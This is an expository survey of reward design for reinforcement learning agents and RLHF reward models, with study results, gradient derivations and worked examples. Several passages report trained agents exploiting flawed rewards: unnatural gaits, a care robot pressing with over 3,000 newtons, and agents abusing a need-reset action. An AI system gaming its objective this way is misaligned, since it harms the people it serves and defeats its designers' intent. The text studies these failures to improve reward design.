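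Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, in a version of the hungry-thirsty task with 200-step episodes. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Comparing algorithms took longer, so for this they used 107 reward functions that experts had written. The algorithms were Q-learning, DDQN (a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network), and PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly.

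They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to 0.13 |

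Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that a pair of reward functions keeps the same order about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some individual differences were large. For example, one reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but for about 6 when it was 0.99.

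The correlations may exaggerate the problem, because many of the 5,196 reward functions probably teach an agent very little, and the order among failures is mostly luck. But the best reward functions also changed between contexts. In 16 of 18 tests, the best reward function in one context did significantly better there than one from the top three in another context. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when fed, regardless of thirst. The thirst penalty that had been important in 2009 was gone, though the small penalty for hunger remained. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the designer's own measure, 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, which had failed badly with the original Q-learner.

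### Thirty experts with an hour each

In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To observe this process, the researchers gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, over half of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the hungry-thirsty task. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the designer's own measure, but 97% of participants still added rewards or penalties of their own.

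Of the 30 final reward functions, 16 had an optimal policy that failed at the task when the food and water were in opposite corners, but only five did when the corners were adjacent.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfitted their rewards, or 15 of the 22 who had tried more than one reward function and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Each of the 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward function that kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps over 5,000 episodes and submitted one that kept them fed for 1,031. The formal definition of overfitting requires the final choice to be better with the expert's own algorithm. The test doesn't check this, so some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward.

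### Scoring moments instead of totals

The invalid rewards had a different cause. Most of the experts (83%) graded the four states by how good each one seemed. For example, being both hungry and thirsty gets −1, being neither gets 1, and the other two states get values in between. But a reinforcement learner adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state can be worth more than the goal if the agent can stay in it.

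One expert's final reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having one need met, and 1 for having both met. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty collects about 0.45 per step without ever eating. If it goes to the food, it gains an extra 0.5 for each bite. But once thirst returns, after ten steps on average, it has to walk back to the water, and it gets about 0.5 less on each thirsty step than it would by staying there.

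Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on how far away the food is. In a four-by-four grid with the food three steps away, an average trip brings about 7.3 bites and 2.7 thirsty steps, so the agent should go. With the food nine steps away, it brings about 3.9 bites and 6.1 thirsty steps, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. The expert remarked during the session that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30% of participants said anything about rewards adding up.

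### When the learner improves

The best reward for an agent depends on its learning algorithm. Overfitting a reward to one learner becomes harmful when a designer changes the learner but keeps the reward, or uses that reward to compare algorithms.

Replacing a weak learner with a stronger one can expose flaws in the reward that the weak one never found. Rewarding an agent for not being thirsty may help a slow learner reach the water, and its training may end before it discovers that it could keep earning the reward by staying there. Booth and colleagues found this flaw directly by checking the experts' rewards with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy. Similarly, the flat bonus in the two-step example could help the one-step planner but harm the full-depth one.

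Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that the designer may tune as a setting of the algorithm. Only the first should be used to judge how well the agent has done. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also call for this separation. In 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, the reward encouraged particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as measuring results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. If a designer wants to guide the learner, potential-based shaping is safer because it does not change the optimal policy.

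### Tools for human designers

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of rewards that express the wrong task with a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The score is Kendall's τ between the person's ranking of whole courses of behaviour and the ranking by total reward. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes one time in ten then averages 4, which places it above staying parked, while most people would place it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs that can be formed from these four behaviours, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

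The score uses totals, so it addresses the error that Booth's experts made. In a study that again used the hungry-thirsty task, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. To guard against overfitting, Muslimani and colleagues judged each reward function by its average results over three algorithms, each with 18 combinations of settings.

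The score does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from, so a designer with a limited learner still has to test for that separately. The score is designed not to change under potential-based shaping, even though shaping can greatly help a limited agent.

Tuning a reward from scratch is harder than choosing between two. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioners had seen the score and 20% when they had not. These averages are very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

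Letting people state goals instead of rewards may not help. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, to specify the behaviour they had seen in short videos. The participants got 53% of the rewards wrong and 82% of the goals, often because they listed as goals things that were true only partway through. When the videos marked which facts had stopped being true, five new participants did about equally well with goals and rewards.

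### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes a reward function as code, then revises it based on the results of training an agent on it, which deliberately fits the reward to that learner. Its prompt includes advice to rewrite the whole function if success rates stay near zero, and to consider rescaling, rewriting or removing any component whose value barely changes during training, because the learner cannot optimise that component as written.

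*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on 21 simulated control tasks, most of them in robotics. In one round on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions, and the agents trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. Only four of 30 refinements to the search procedure clearly helped, and a new method that combined a few simple choices did better than all six methods. Automated search therefore finds good rewards for a given learner, and researchers now have a fair way to compare methods.

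The rewards it found were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random ones were. But further rounds of revision generally brought them no closer, and closeness had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents did. The rewards are therefore not simply approximations of the benchmark's, as one would expect if a reward's value lies partly in how it helps a particular learner.

Such studies seldom test whether the rewards suit other learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used one fixed learner for each benchmark. On some robot-arm tasks it deliberately used a modest one, because a stronger learner would solve several of them with almost any reasonable reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which searches for rewards that improve a language model's reasoning, leaves other base models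 and optimisers to later work.

Evidence is mixed on how well rewards found by search generalise. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that some of its rewards produced much better policies by exploiting the conditions of the search, but could generalise poorly. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports that its rewards, which were computed by neural networks, did not seem to overfit to the learner's settings and could also train algorithms not used in the search.

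A search also reproduces the faults of the measure it uses to select results. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 comparison watched videos of the trained agents. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A simple script that hopped backwards scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

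*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) kept the learner the same and changed the environment. Agents received an added reward for meeting four simulated needs, which they did by seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. An automated search set the strength of each need using two puzzle tasks. On a third task, agents with this reward averaged a 46% success rate over training, compared with less than 1% for agents that had only the task's own reward. Agents with a hand-designed reward that singled out the key and the locked door averaged 77%.

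Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that reset all four needs without penalty. Taking this action once at the start gave an agent the maximum added reward possible in a whole episode. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved with no added reward. The search could not have penalised this weakness because the action did not exist while it ran. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits and more varied tasks in the search. A designer who expects to change the learner could include several learners for the same reason.

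## Computing the agent's reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues found the best reward for the hungry-thirsty grid by training agents on 3,240 candidates. They could do this because each candidate had only four numbers. With ten numbers and ten possible values for each, a designer would have ten billion rewards to try. The designer can avoid trying them all by using a gradient, which gives the rate at which the designer's return changes with each number in the reward. The designer can then adjust all the numbers at once, in small steps.

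We write $w$ for these numbers, the reward's *weights*, and $J$ for the designer's expected return. The weights affect $J$ only through the agent's behaviour, so the designer needs to know how that behaviour responds to a small change in the reward.

### A planner that adjusts its reward as it acts

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues worked out this gradient for planners of limited depth. A planner turns its reward into behaviour, so they treated the reward weights as an indirect description of the policy. The gradient then combines the effect of the action probabilities on the designer's return, which standard *policy-gradient* methods already estimate from experience, with the effect of the weights on those probabilities.

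The second part exists only if behaviour changes smoothly. A planner that always takes the highest-valued action ignores a small change in its reward until the change reverses the order of two actions, and then it switches completely. Sorg and colleagues therefore used a *softmax* agent, which takes action $a$ with probability

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{Q_d(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_d(b)/\tau}}.$$

Here $Q_d(a)$ is the value of $a$ when the agent looks $d$ steps ahead, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the best action, and at a high one it acts almost at random. Writing $\nabla_w$ for the list of derivatives with respect to each weight,

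$$\nabla_w\, \mu(a) = \frac{\mu(a)}{\tau}\Big[\nabla_w Q_d(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\, \nabla_w Q_d(b)\Big].$$

Raising a weight makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than the average across actions. The planner can compute $\nabla_w Q_d$ in the same search as $Q_d$, using the reward's derivative in place of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for the birds, the derivative with respect to a weight is the expected discounted total of that weight's feature along the planned path.

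After each action, the agent adds $\nabla_w\,\mu(a)/\mu(a)$ to a decaying sum. When the designer's reward arrives, the agent moves the weights in the direction of that sum, in proportion to the reward, which makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. The search takes place within one agent's lifetime.

Sorg and colleagues tested this method in the three-corridor worm grid, starting each agent with the designer's own reward. Agents with a separate weight for every pair of observation and action approached optimal foraging whatever their planning depth. With a few recency features instead, planners of depth 3 to 5 approached it faster, but shallower planners ended up foraging less well. Agents whose model of the grid left out the inner walls also reached the optimum, but took more than ten times as long. Among these, the depth-0 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest. At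 depth 0 an action's value is just its reward, and the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient.

### Differentiating through a learner

A planner works out its behaviour afresh at every step, so a new reward takes effect at once. Most reinforcement learners change gradually over thousands of updates. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, computed the gradient for learners of this kind. Their designer supplies two rewards. The primary reward $r_p$ measures success, for example by giving 1 at the goal. The hint $r_{\text{aux}}$ expresses a guess about how to get there, and may be wrong. The agent trains on a blend whose weights can differ from state to state:

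$$r_w(s,a) = w_1(s) + w_2(s)\, r_p(s,a) + w_3(s)\, r_{\text{aux}}(s,a).$$

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the agent's policy, such as the connection strengths of a neural network, and $\theta(w)$ their values after training on $r_w$. The designer's return $J(\theta)$ counts only $r_p$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dw}.$$

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the designer's reward, evaluated at the trained policy. The second is how the trained policy would have changed if the agent's reward had been slightly different.

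One way to find the second factor is to follow the training update by update. Suppose that each update is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\Delta(\theta_k, w)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ is the direction in which the learner moves. Write $D_k = d\theta_k/dw$ for the reward's effect so far. Differentiating both sides gives

$$D_{k+1} = D_k + \alpha\,(H_k D_k + A_k), \qquad H_k = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}, \quad A_k = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w}, \quad D_0 = 0.$$

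$A_k$ is the reward's direct effect on the current update, and $H_k D_k$ carries forward its effect on earlier ones. This *unrolled* method describes the learner wherever its training stops. However, it has to record every update, so memory and computing time grow with the length of training. Many methods therefore unroll only one or a few updates and miss slower effects.

*Implicit differentiation* needs only the end point. Assume that the learner trains until its updates stop, so that $\Delta(\theta(w), w) = 0$. If this holds for every nearby reward too, the left side stays at zero as $w$ changes, and its derivative is also zero:

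$$A + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dJ}{dw} = -\frac{dJ}{d\theta}\, H^{-1} A.$$

The unrolled recursion gives the same answer if it settles, because $D_{k+1} = D_k$ requires $HD + A = 0$.

The expensive part is $H^{-1}$. For a policy with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues use a short series instead. With the signs used here, it is

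$$-H^{-1} \approx \eta\,\big[I + (I+\eta H) + (I+\eta H)^2 + \dots + (I+\eta H)^n\big],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The terms shrink if the learner's end point is stable. A computer can multiply a vector by $H$ without ever writing $H$ out, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient. In their experiments $n$ was 5. The cost of each reward update then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, however long the training was.

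Several blends may serve the designer equally well, including one that gives the hint no weight. To choose between them, Gupta and colleagues also let the search set the agent's discount factor, and penalised high discount factors. An agent with a low discount factor can do well only if its reward gives prompt and useful feedback, so the penalty favours such rewards.

### Two actions and a softmax agent

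A small example shows how much depends on what stands at the lower level. The designer gets 1 if the agent takes action X and 0 if it takes Y. The agent receives a reward of $k$ for X and 0 for Y, so $k = 1$ is the designer's own utility. A softmax agent takes X with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the agent takes X 73% of the time when $k = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $k = 5$, so the designer does better by exaggerating the reward. Increasing $k$ further always helps slightly, so there is no best reward unless the designer caps $k$.

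A softmax policy is the one that maximises expected reward plus $\tau$ times its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The agent therefore maximises its objective perfectly, but that objective includes variety, which the designer doesn't value. Scaling up the reward makes variety count for less.

The implicit formula gives the same result. Let the policy have one parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let the agent climb the gradient of $pk$ plus $\tau$ times the entropy. Its update direction is

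$$\Delta = p(1-p)(k - \tau\theta),$$

which reaches zero at $\theta = k/\tau$. At that point $A = p(1-p)$ and $H = -\tau p(1-p)$, so $d\theta/dk = 1/\tau$. The designer's return is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives $dJ/dk = p(1-p)/\tau$, or 0.197 when $k$ and $\tau$ are both 1. If $\tau$ is zero, $\Delta$ stays positive at every $\theta$. The learner then never stops, and the formula has no end point to work from.

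A third possible lower level is a learner that has no preference for variety but trains only briefly. If it starts with an even split between the actions and makes a single update with a learning rate of 1, it reaches $\theta = k/4$.

| Lower level | Designer's return at $k=1$ | Designer's return at $k=5$ | $dJ/dk$ at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax optimum, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.197 |
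| One learning update | 0.562 | 0.777 | 0.062 |

If the agent maximises exactly, the designer has no reason to change the reward's scale. A larger scale helps the softmax agent however long it trains. It helps the hurried learner by making up for missing updates, so it would matter less if that agent had more updates.

Much of the research on *bilevel reinforcement learning*, in which the lower level is a reinforcement learning problem, uses the softmax optimum. In *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024) add entropy because it makes the agent's best response unique and differentiable. In their method, the designer can estimate the gradient by watching the agent act, without knowing which algorithm it learned with. But if the agent always ends near the same optimum, a reward that makes learning faster scores no higher for doing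 so. The small thirst penalty that helped the Q-learner in the hungry-thirsty grid would then be much less useful.

Gupta and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They define the lower level as the point where the learner's actual update rule converges, even if that rule is flawed. The usual policy-gradient update, for example, omits a discounting term, so it doesn't follow the gradient of any function. They prove that some reward and discount factor would make the flawed update equal to the correct one. The reward in the proof contains the long-term value of each action under the current policy, so it would have to change as the agent learned. As with the ideal shaping potential, a designer usually couldn't write this reward down in advance.

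### Misleading hints

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on hints of varying quality. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. The good hint gave 5 whenever the agent chose the same action as a controller known to work, and −1 otherwise. The misleading hint reversed both signs. In MountainCar, the agent earns 1 for getting an underpowered car up a hill, which it can do only by rocking the car back and forth. The good hint rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, and a partly useful one rewarded speed.

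| How the agent used the hint | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blend | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added to the designer's reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Learning the blend slightly lowered the agent's performance when the CartPole hint was good and kept it from failing when the hint was bad. The odd results for shaping in three of the four columns arise because those hints depend on the agent's action, and shaping's guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The speed hint meets this condition, but Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier, so a learner of this type may gain nothing from it.

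All three methods used the hint, so the table does not show how the agents would have done on the designer's reward alone. The method is useful when a hint is good in some places and bad in others, or when the designer can't tell whether it is bad. A designer who knew it was bad would leave it out. In one grid, the hint drew the agent back to the start from nearby squares but towards the goal from squares further on. The learned weights cancelled the hint near the start. In another grid, the agent got 100 at the goal and a hint of 50 for entering the centre. Agents that added the two circled the centre, while the learned weights turned the hint into a penalty.

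The largest test used a simulated running robot with a penalty for using its motors. With the standard penalty, the robot learned to run under every method. When the penalty was four times as large, only the implicit and unrolled versions of the learned blend made progress. All the experiments together took 15 to 16 years of processor time.

### Flat ground and ties

Small changes in a reward often don't change the trained policy. The gradient is then zero, so the designer can't tell how to adjust the reward. Gupta and colleagues penalise large policy parameters, which makes the trained policy shift gradually with the reward. Thoma and colleagues use entropy for the same purpose, but the gradient can still be nearly zero. In the two-action example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces $dJ/dk$ at $k = 1$ from 0.197 to about 0.0005, because the agent already takes X almost every time.

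Without smoothing, the agent may also be indifferent between actions that matter a lot to the designer. Suppose the agent gets 1 from Y and nothing from X, and the designer offers a bonus of $x$ for X. At $x = 1$ the agent is indifferent. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the two usual assumptions about such ties. Under *optimistic* tie-breaking, the agent chooses the action the designer prefers, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Under *pessimistic* tie-breaking, it chooses the action the designer likes least, so the bonus has to be above 1. If bonuses cost money, the designer then wants the smallest bonus above 1, but there is no such number, so the designer's problem has no solution. If the budget is exactly 1, the designer cannot break the tie.

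Most methods are optimistic, often without much discussion. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that the designer's payoff may then collapse if the agent breaks a tie the other way, if the designer has slightly misjudged what the agent values, or if the agent is not quite rational. They propose an allocation of rewards that withstands all three, within limits. Such an allocation exists if the designer could reach the best optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget. In the example, any budget above 1 is enough. A softmax agent needs no tie-breaking rule, because it takes X half the time when $x = 1$.

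### Local optima

Following a gradient moves the search uphill from its starting point. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a designer can pay two agents to change course, at a cost of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The designer gains 5 if only one changes course and 6 if both do.

| Payments to the two agents | Designer's gain, less payments |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
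| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

Each row is a point where a search that takes small steps stops. A designer who starts at a payment of 0 stays there, because a small payment costs money and changes nothing.

To solve larger problems, Wei and colleagues add the agents' policies to the variables being optimised, subject to the constraint that each agent does as well for itself as it can. This avoids $H$, and it is optimistic because the search picks whichever best response suits the designer. They tried it on two simulated robots that a designer pays to visit less attractive goals, with starting payments of 2 for each robot. The designer ended with 0.07 when the search began from the robots' own best responses, the most natural starting point because it is how the robots would actually behave. Beginning from the policies that were best for the designer gave 8.94, and a mixed start gave 1.75.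 All three runs converged and very nearly satisfied the constraint.

Noise can help. Thoma and colleagues found that in some cases the errors in their sampled gradients carried the search past poor local optima.

### What the proofs guarantee

The strongest recent guarantees concern the amount of data a search needs. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the softmax optimum to remove $H$ from the calculation. At that optimum, the log-probability of an action is $(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau$, where $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of the action values. Therefore

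$$\nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\nabla_w Q(s,a) - \nabla_w V(s)}{\tau}.$$

The agent can learn both terms on the right the way it learns any long-term value, using the reward's derivative in place of the reward. Sorg and colleagues' planner did the same inside its search.

The theorem states that the average squared gradient of the designer's objective falls to $\varepsilon$ after a number of reward updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A 2025 predecessor needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$. Reducing this average tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many samples, compared with 1,000 times as many for the predecessor.

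A small gradient shows only that the search has stopped. All three of Wei and colleagues' runs would pass this test. If the agent's network cannot represent the softmax policy or estimate values accurately, the theorem leaves an error that more data cannot remove. It also assumes that the agent's own learning problem has no flat places except at its best policies. Even the two-action agent meets this condition only if its probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Near 0 or 1, $p(1-p)$ is almost zero, so learning is very slow however far the agent is from its best policy. The theorem excludes this case by assuming bounded log-probabilities.

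In practice, designers seldom wait for the agent to finish learning before changing the reward. Gupta and colleagues' agents made 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, each time starting from the previous policy. The implicit formula assumes that updates have stopped, so its answer is only approximate. Gupta and colleagues argue that the error is bounded if the policy is close to where it would settle. This is harder to ensure when the reward changes quickly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the relationship between the speed of such changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

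### Searching without a gradient

Some designers can't compute a gradient because all they see is a score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for weaknesses in a client's network. The client may be willing to report how well the software did but not what it saw. The paper therefore uses an *evolution strategy*, which draws candidate reward weights at random, trains an agent on each, ranks the results and shifts the next draw towards the better candidates. This procedure doesn't require the agent to be differentiable or to have finished learning. It ranks each reward by how well the agent does after a fixed amount of training.

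The agents controlled four simulated robots and trained under standard physics. The search scored them in 25 other versions of each world, with altered mass and either altered friction or altered gravity. In each of up to 100 rounds, it tried 60 rewards and trained an agent on each for 81,920 steps, so a full search took about 490 million steps. The final test used 100 new versions. For comparison, a third group of agents trained in the 25 altered versions as well as the standard one.

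| Average test score | Standard reward | Evolved reward | Trained in all 26 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

The evolved rewards did better than the standard one on every robot, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None could have been, because with five trials per method the smallest p-value the test can give is 2/252 (0.0079), which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The search also didn't converge, because rankings based on partly trained agents were unreliable.

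It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rewards. Each round, the search kept the best-scoring of 60 agents and trained the next round's agents from it. The same selection with the standard reward might also have raised scores, because the outcome of training depends partly on chance. Usaratniwart and colleagues recommend running that comparison.

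## Choosing a reward model for a language model

The searches described so far train an agent on each candidate reward and keep the reward that gave the best results. This is rarely practical for language models, so developers usually just measure how often a reward matches people's judgement of which of two answers is better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even when a reward matches these judgements every time, a language model trained on it can improve very little in the time available.

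### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. It therefore gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. These probabilities form a policy, with prompts as the situations and answers as the actions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adjusts this policy in three steps.

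1. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. The result is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually another language model with a single number as its output, to predict these choices. In the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $e^{r(x,y)}/(e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')})$, where $r$ is the reward model's score.
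3. The language model answers a set of training prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. It tries to increase

$$E_x\Big[E_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving.

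In the two-level problem, the reward model is the agent's objective and the third step is the agent's algorithm. The designer's utility is the *true reward*, which people's choices are assumed to reflect. Developers usually stop training after a few passes through the prompts, so they need a reward model that raises the true reward quickly.

### Accuracy and variance

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. This share can depend on where the answers come from. *On-policy* answers come from the language model being trained, and *off-policy* answers come from elsewhere, such as a public benchmark.

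The *reward variance* measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a particular language model tends to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Changing the distances between scores can change their variance, but it doesn't affect accuracy as long as the order stays the same. Variance also depends on the language model, because score differences between answers it almost never gives have little effect on it.

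### A strict grader and a lenient one

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The language model gives A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Each answer has its own adjustable parameter, and the probabilities are a softmax of these parameters. If $\bar r$ is the average score under the current policy, the gradient of expected reward for an answer's parameter is

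$$\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r).$$

Suppose a language model can give three answers, of which A is the best, B is middling and C is the worst. A strict reward model scores them 1, −0.9 and −1, and a lenient one scores them 1, 0.9 and −1. Both models have the same range and rank the answers correctly. A third, muddled reward model ranks C above B. When the language model is trained on one of these reward models, the true reward initially rises at a rate given by the dot product, taken over the answers, of that reward model's gradient and the true reward's gradient.

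| Reward in training | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Gradient for A, B, C | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, 0, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.270 | 0.255, −0.240, −0.015 | 0.123 |
| Strict | 1, −0.9, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.904 | 0.476, −0.465, −0.010 | 0.233 |
| Lenient | 1, 0.9, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.040 | 0.035, −0.015, −0.019 | 0.013 |
| Muddled | 1, −1, −0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.998 | 0.500, −0.490, −0.009 | 0.245 |

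The strict model starts about 18 times as fast as the lenient one and nearly twice as fast as the true reward. The muddled model is faster still, because its mistake concerns an answer that the language model hardly ever gives. All four rewards rank A highest, so a perfect maximiser would always answer A with any of them.

Suppose a weaker language model gives A 1% of the time, B 49% and C 50%. The reward models' variances are then exactly swapped, with 0.904 for the lenient one and 0.040 for the strict one. The weaker language model rarely produces A, so at first it learns fastest from a reward that clearly separates B from C.

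### Three results and their conditions

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of what the example shows. They measure the time $t_\gamma$ that training takes to raise an expected reward by a chosen amount $\gamma$. Their bound is

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average variance})^{1/3}},$$

where the average is over the training prompts, under the starting policy. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score, with or without the KL penalty. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. In principle that response could grow during training and make up for a low variance, but the experiments gave no sign that it does.

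Earlier work had shown that a low variance makes the gradient small, but that alone would not rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and learning must be slow. However, a high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

The next result applies to any starting policy and any answer $y$ whose true reward exceeds the current average by more than $\gamma$. There is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gain takes arbitrarily long. There is also a very inaccurate one, with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers, under which the time is at most proportional to $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the starting probability of $y$. The inaccurate model scores $y$ far above all the other answers and ranks the rest wrongly, like the muddled model in the example.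 The bound on the time can still be very large, since a language model may have only a minute probability of writing any particular long answer word for word.

The same proof works for almost any two levels of accuracy, so it shows that a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which reward models will train a language model well. It doesn't show that accurate reward models train one badly.

Finally, there are pairs of reward models and pairs of groups of starting policies such that each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. All the policies start with the same expected true reward, but they differ in which good answer they already give with reasonable probability, and this determines which reward model trains them quickly.

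All three results assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The bound on learning time covers ordinary language models, which produce answers token by token. The other two results assume a *tabular* policy, in which every answer has its own parameter, as in the example, so the policy cannot generalise from one answer to similar ones. Both also require that the KL penalty is not too large.

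### Six reward models for one language model

To test this, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used ArmoRM, a high-quality public reward model, in place of human judges. They first trained the language model, Pythia-2.8B, on 10,000 examples from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They used about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset to train reward models and about 8,300 for the reinforcement learning.

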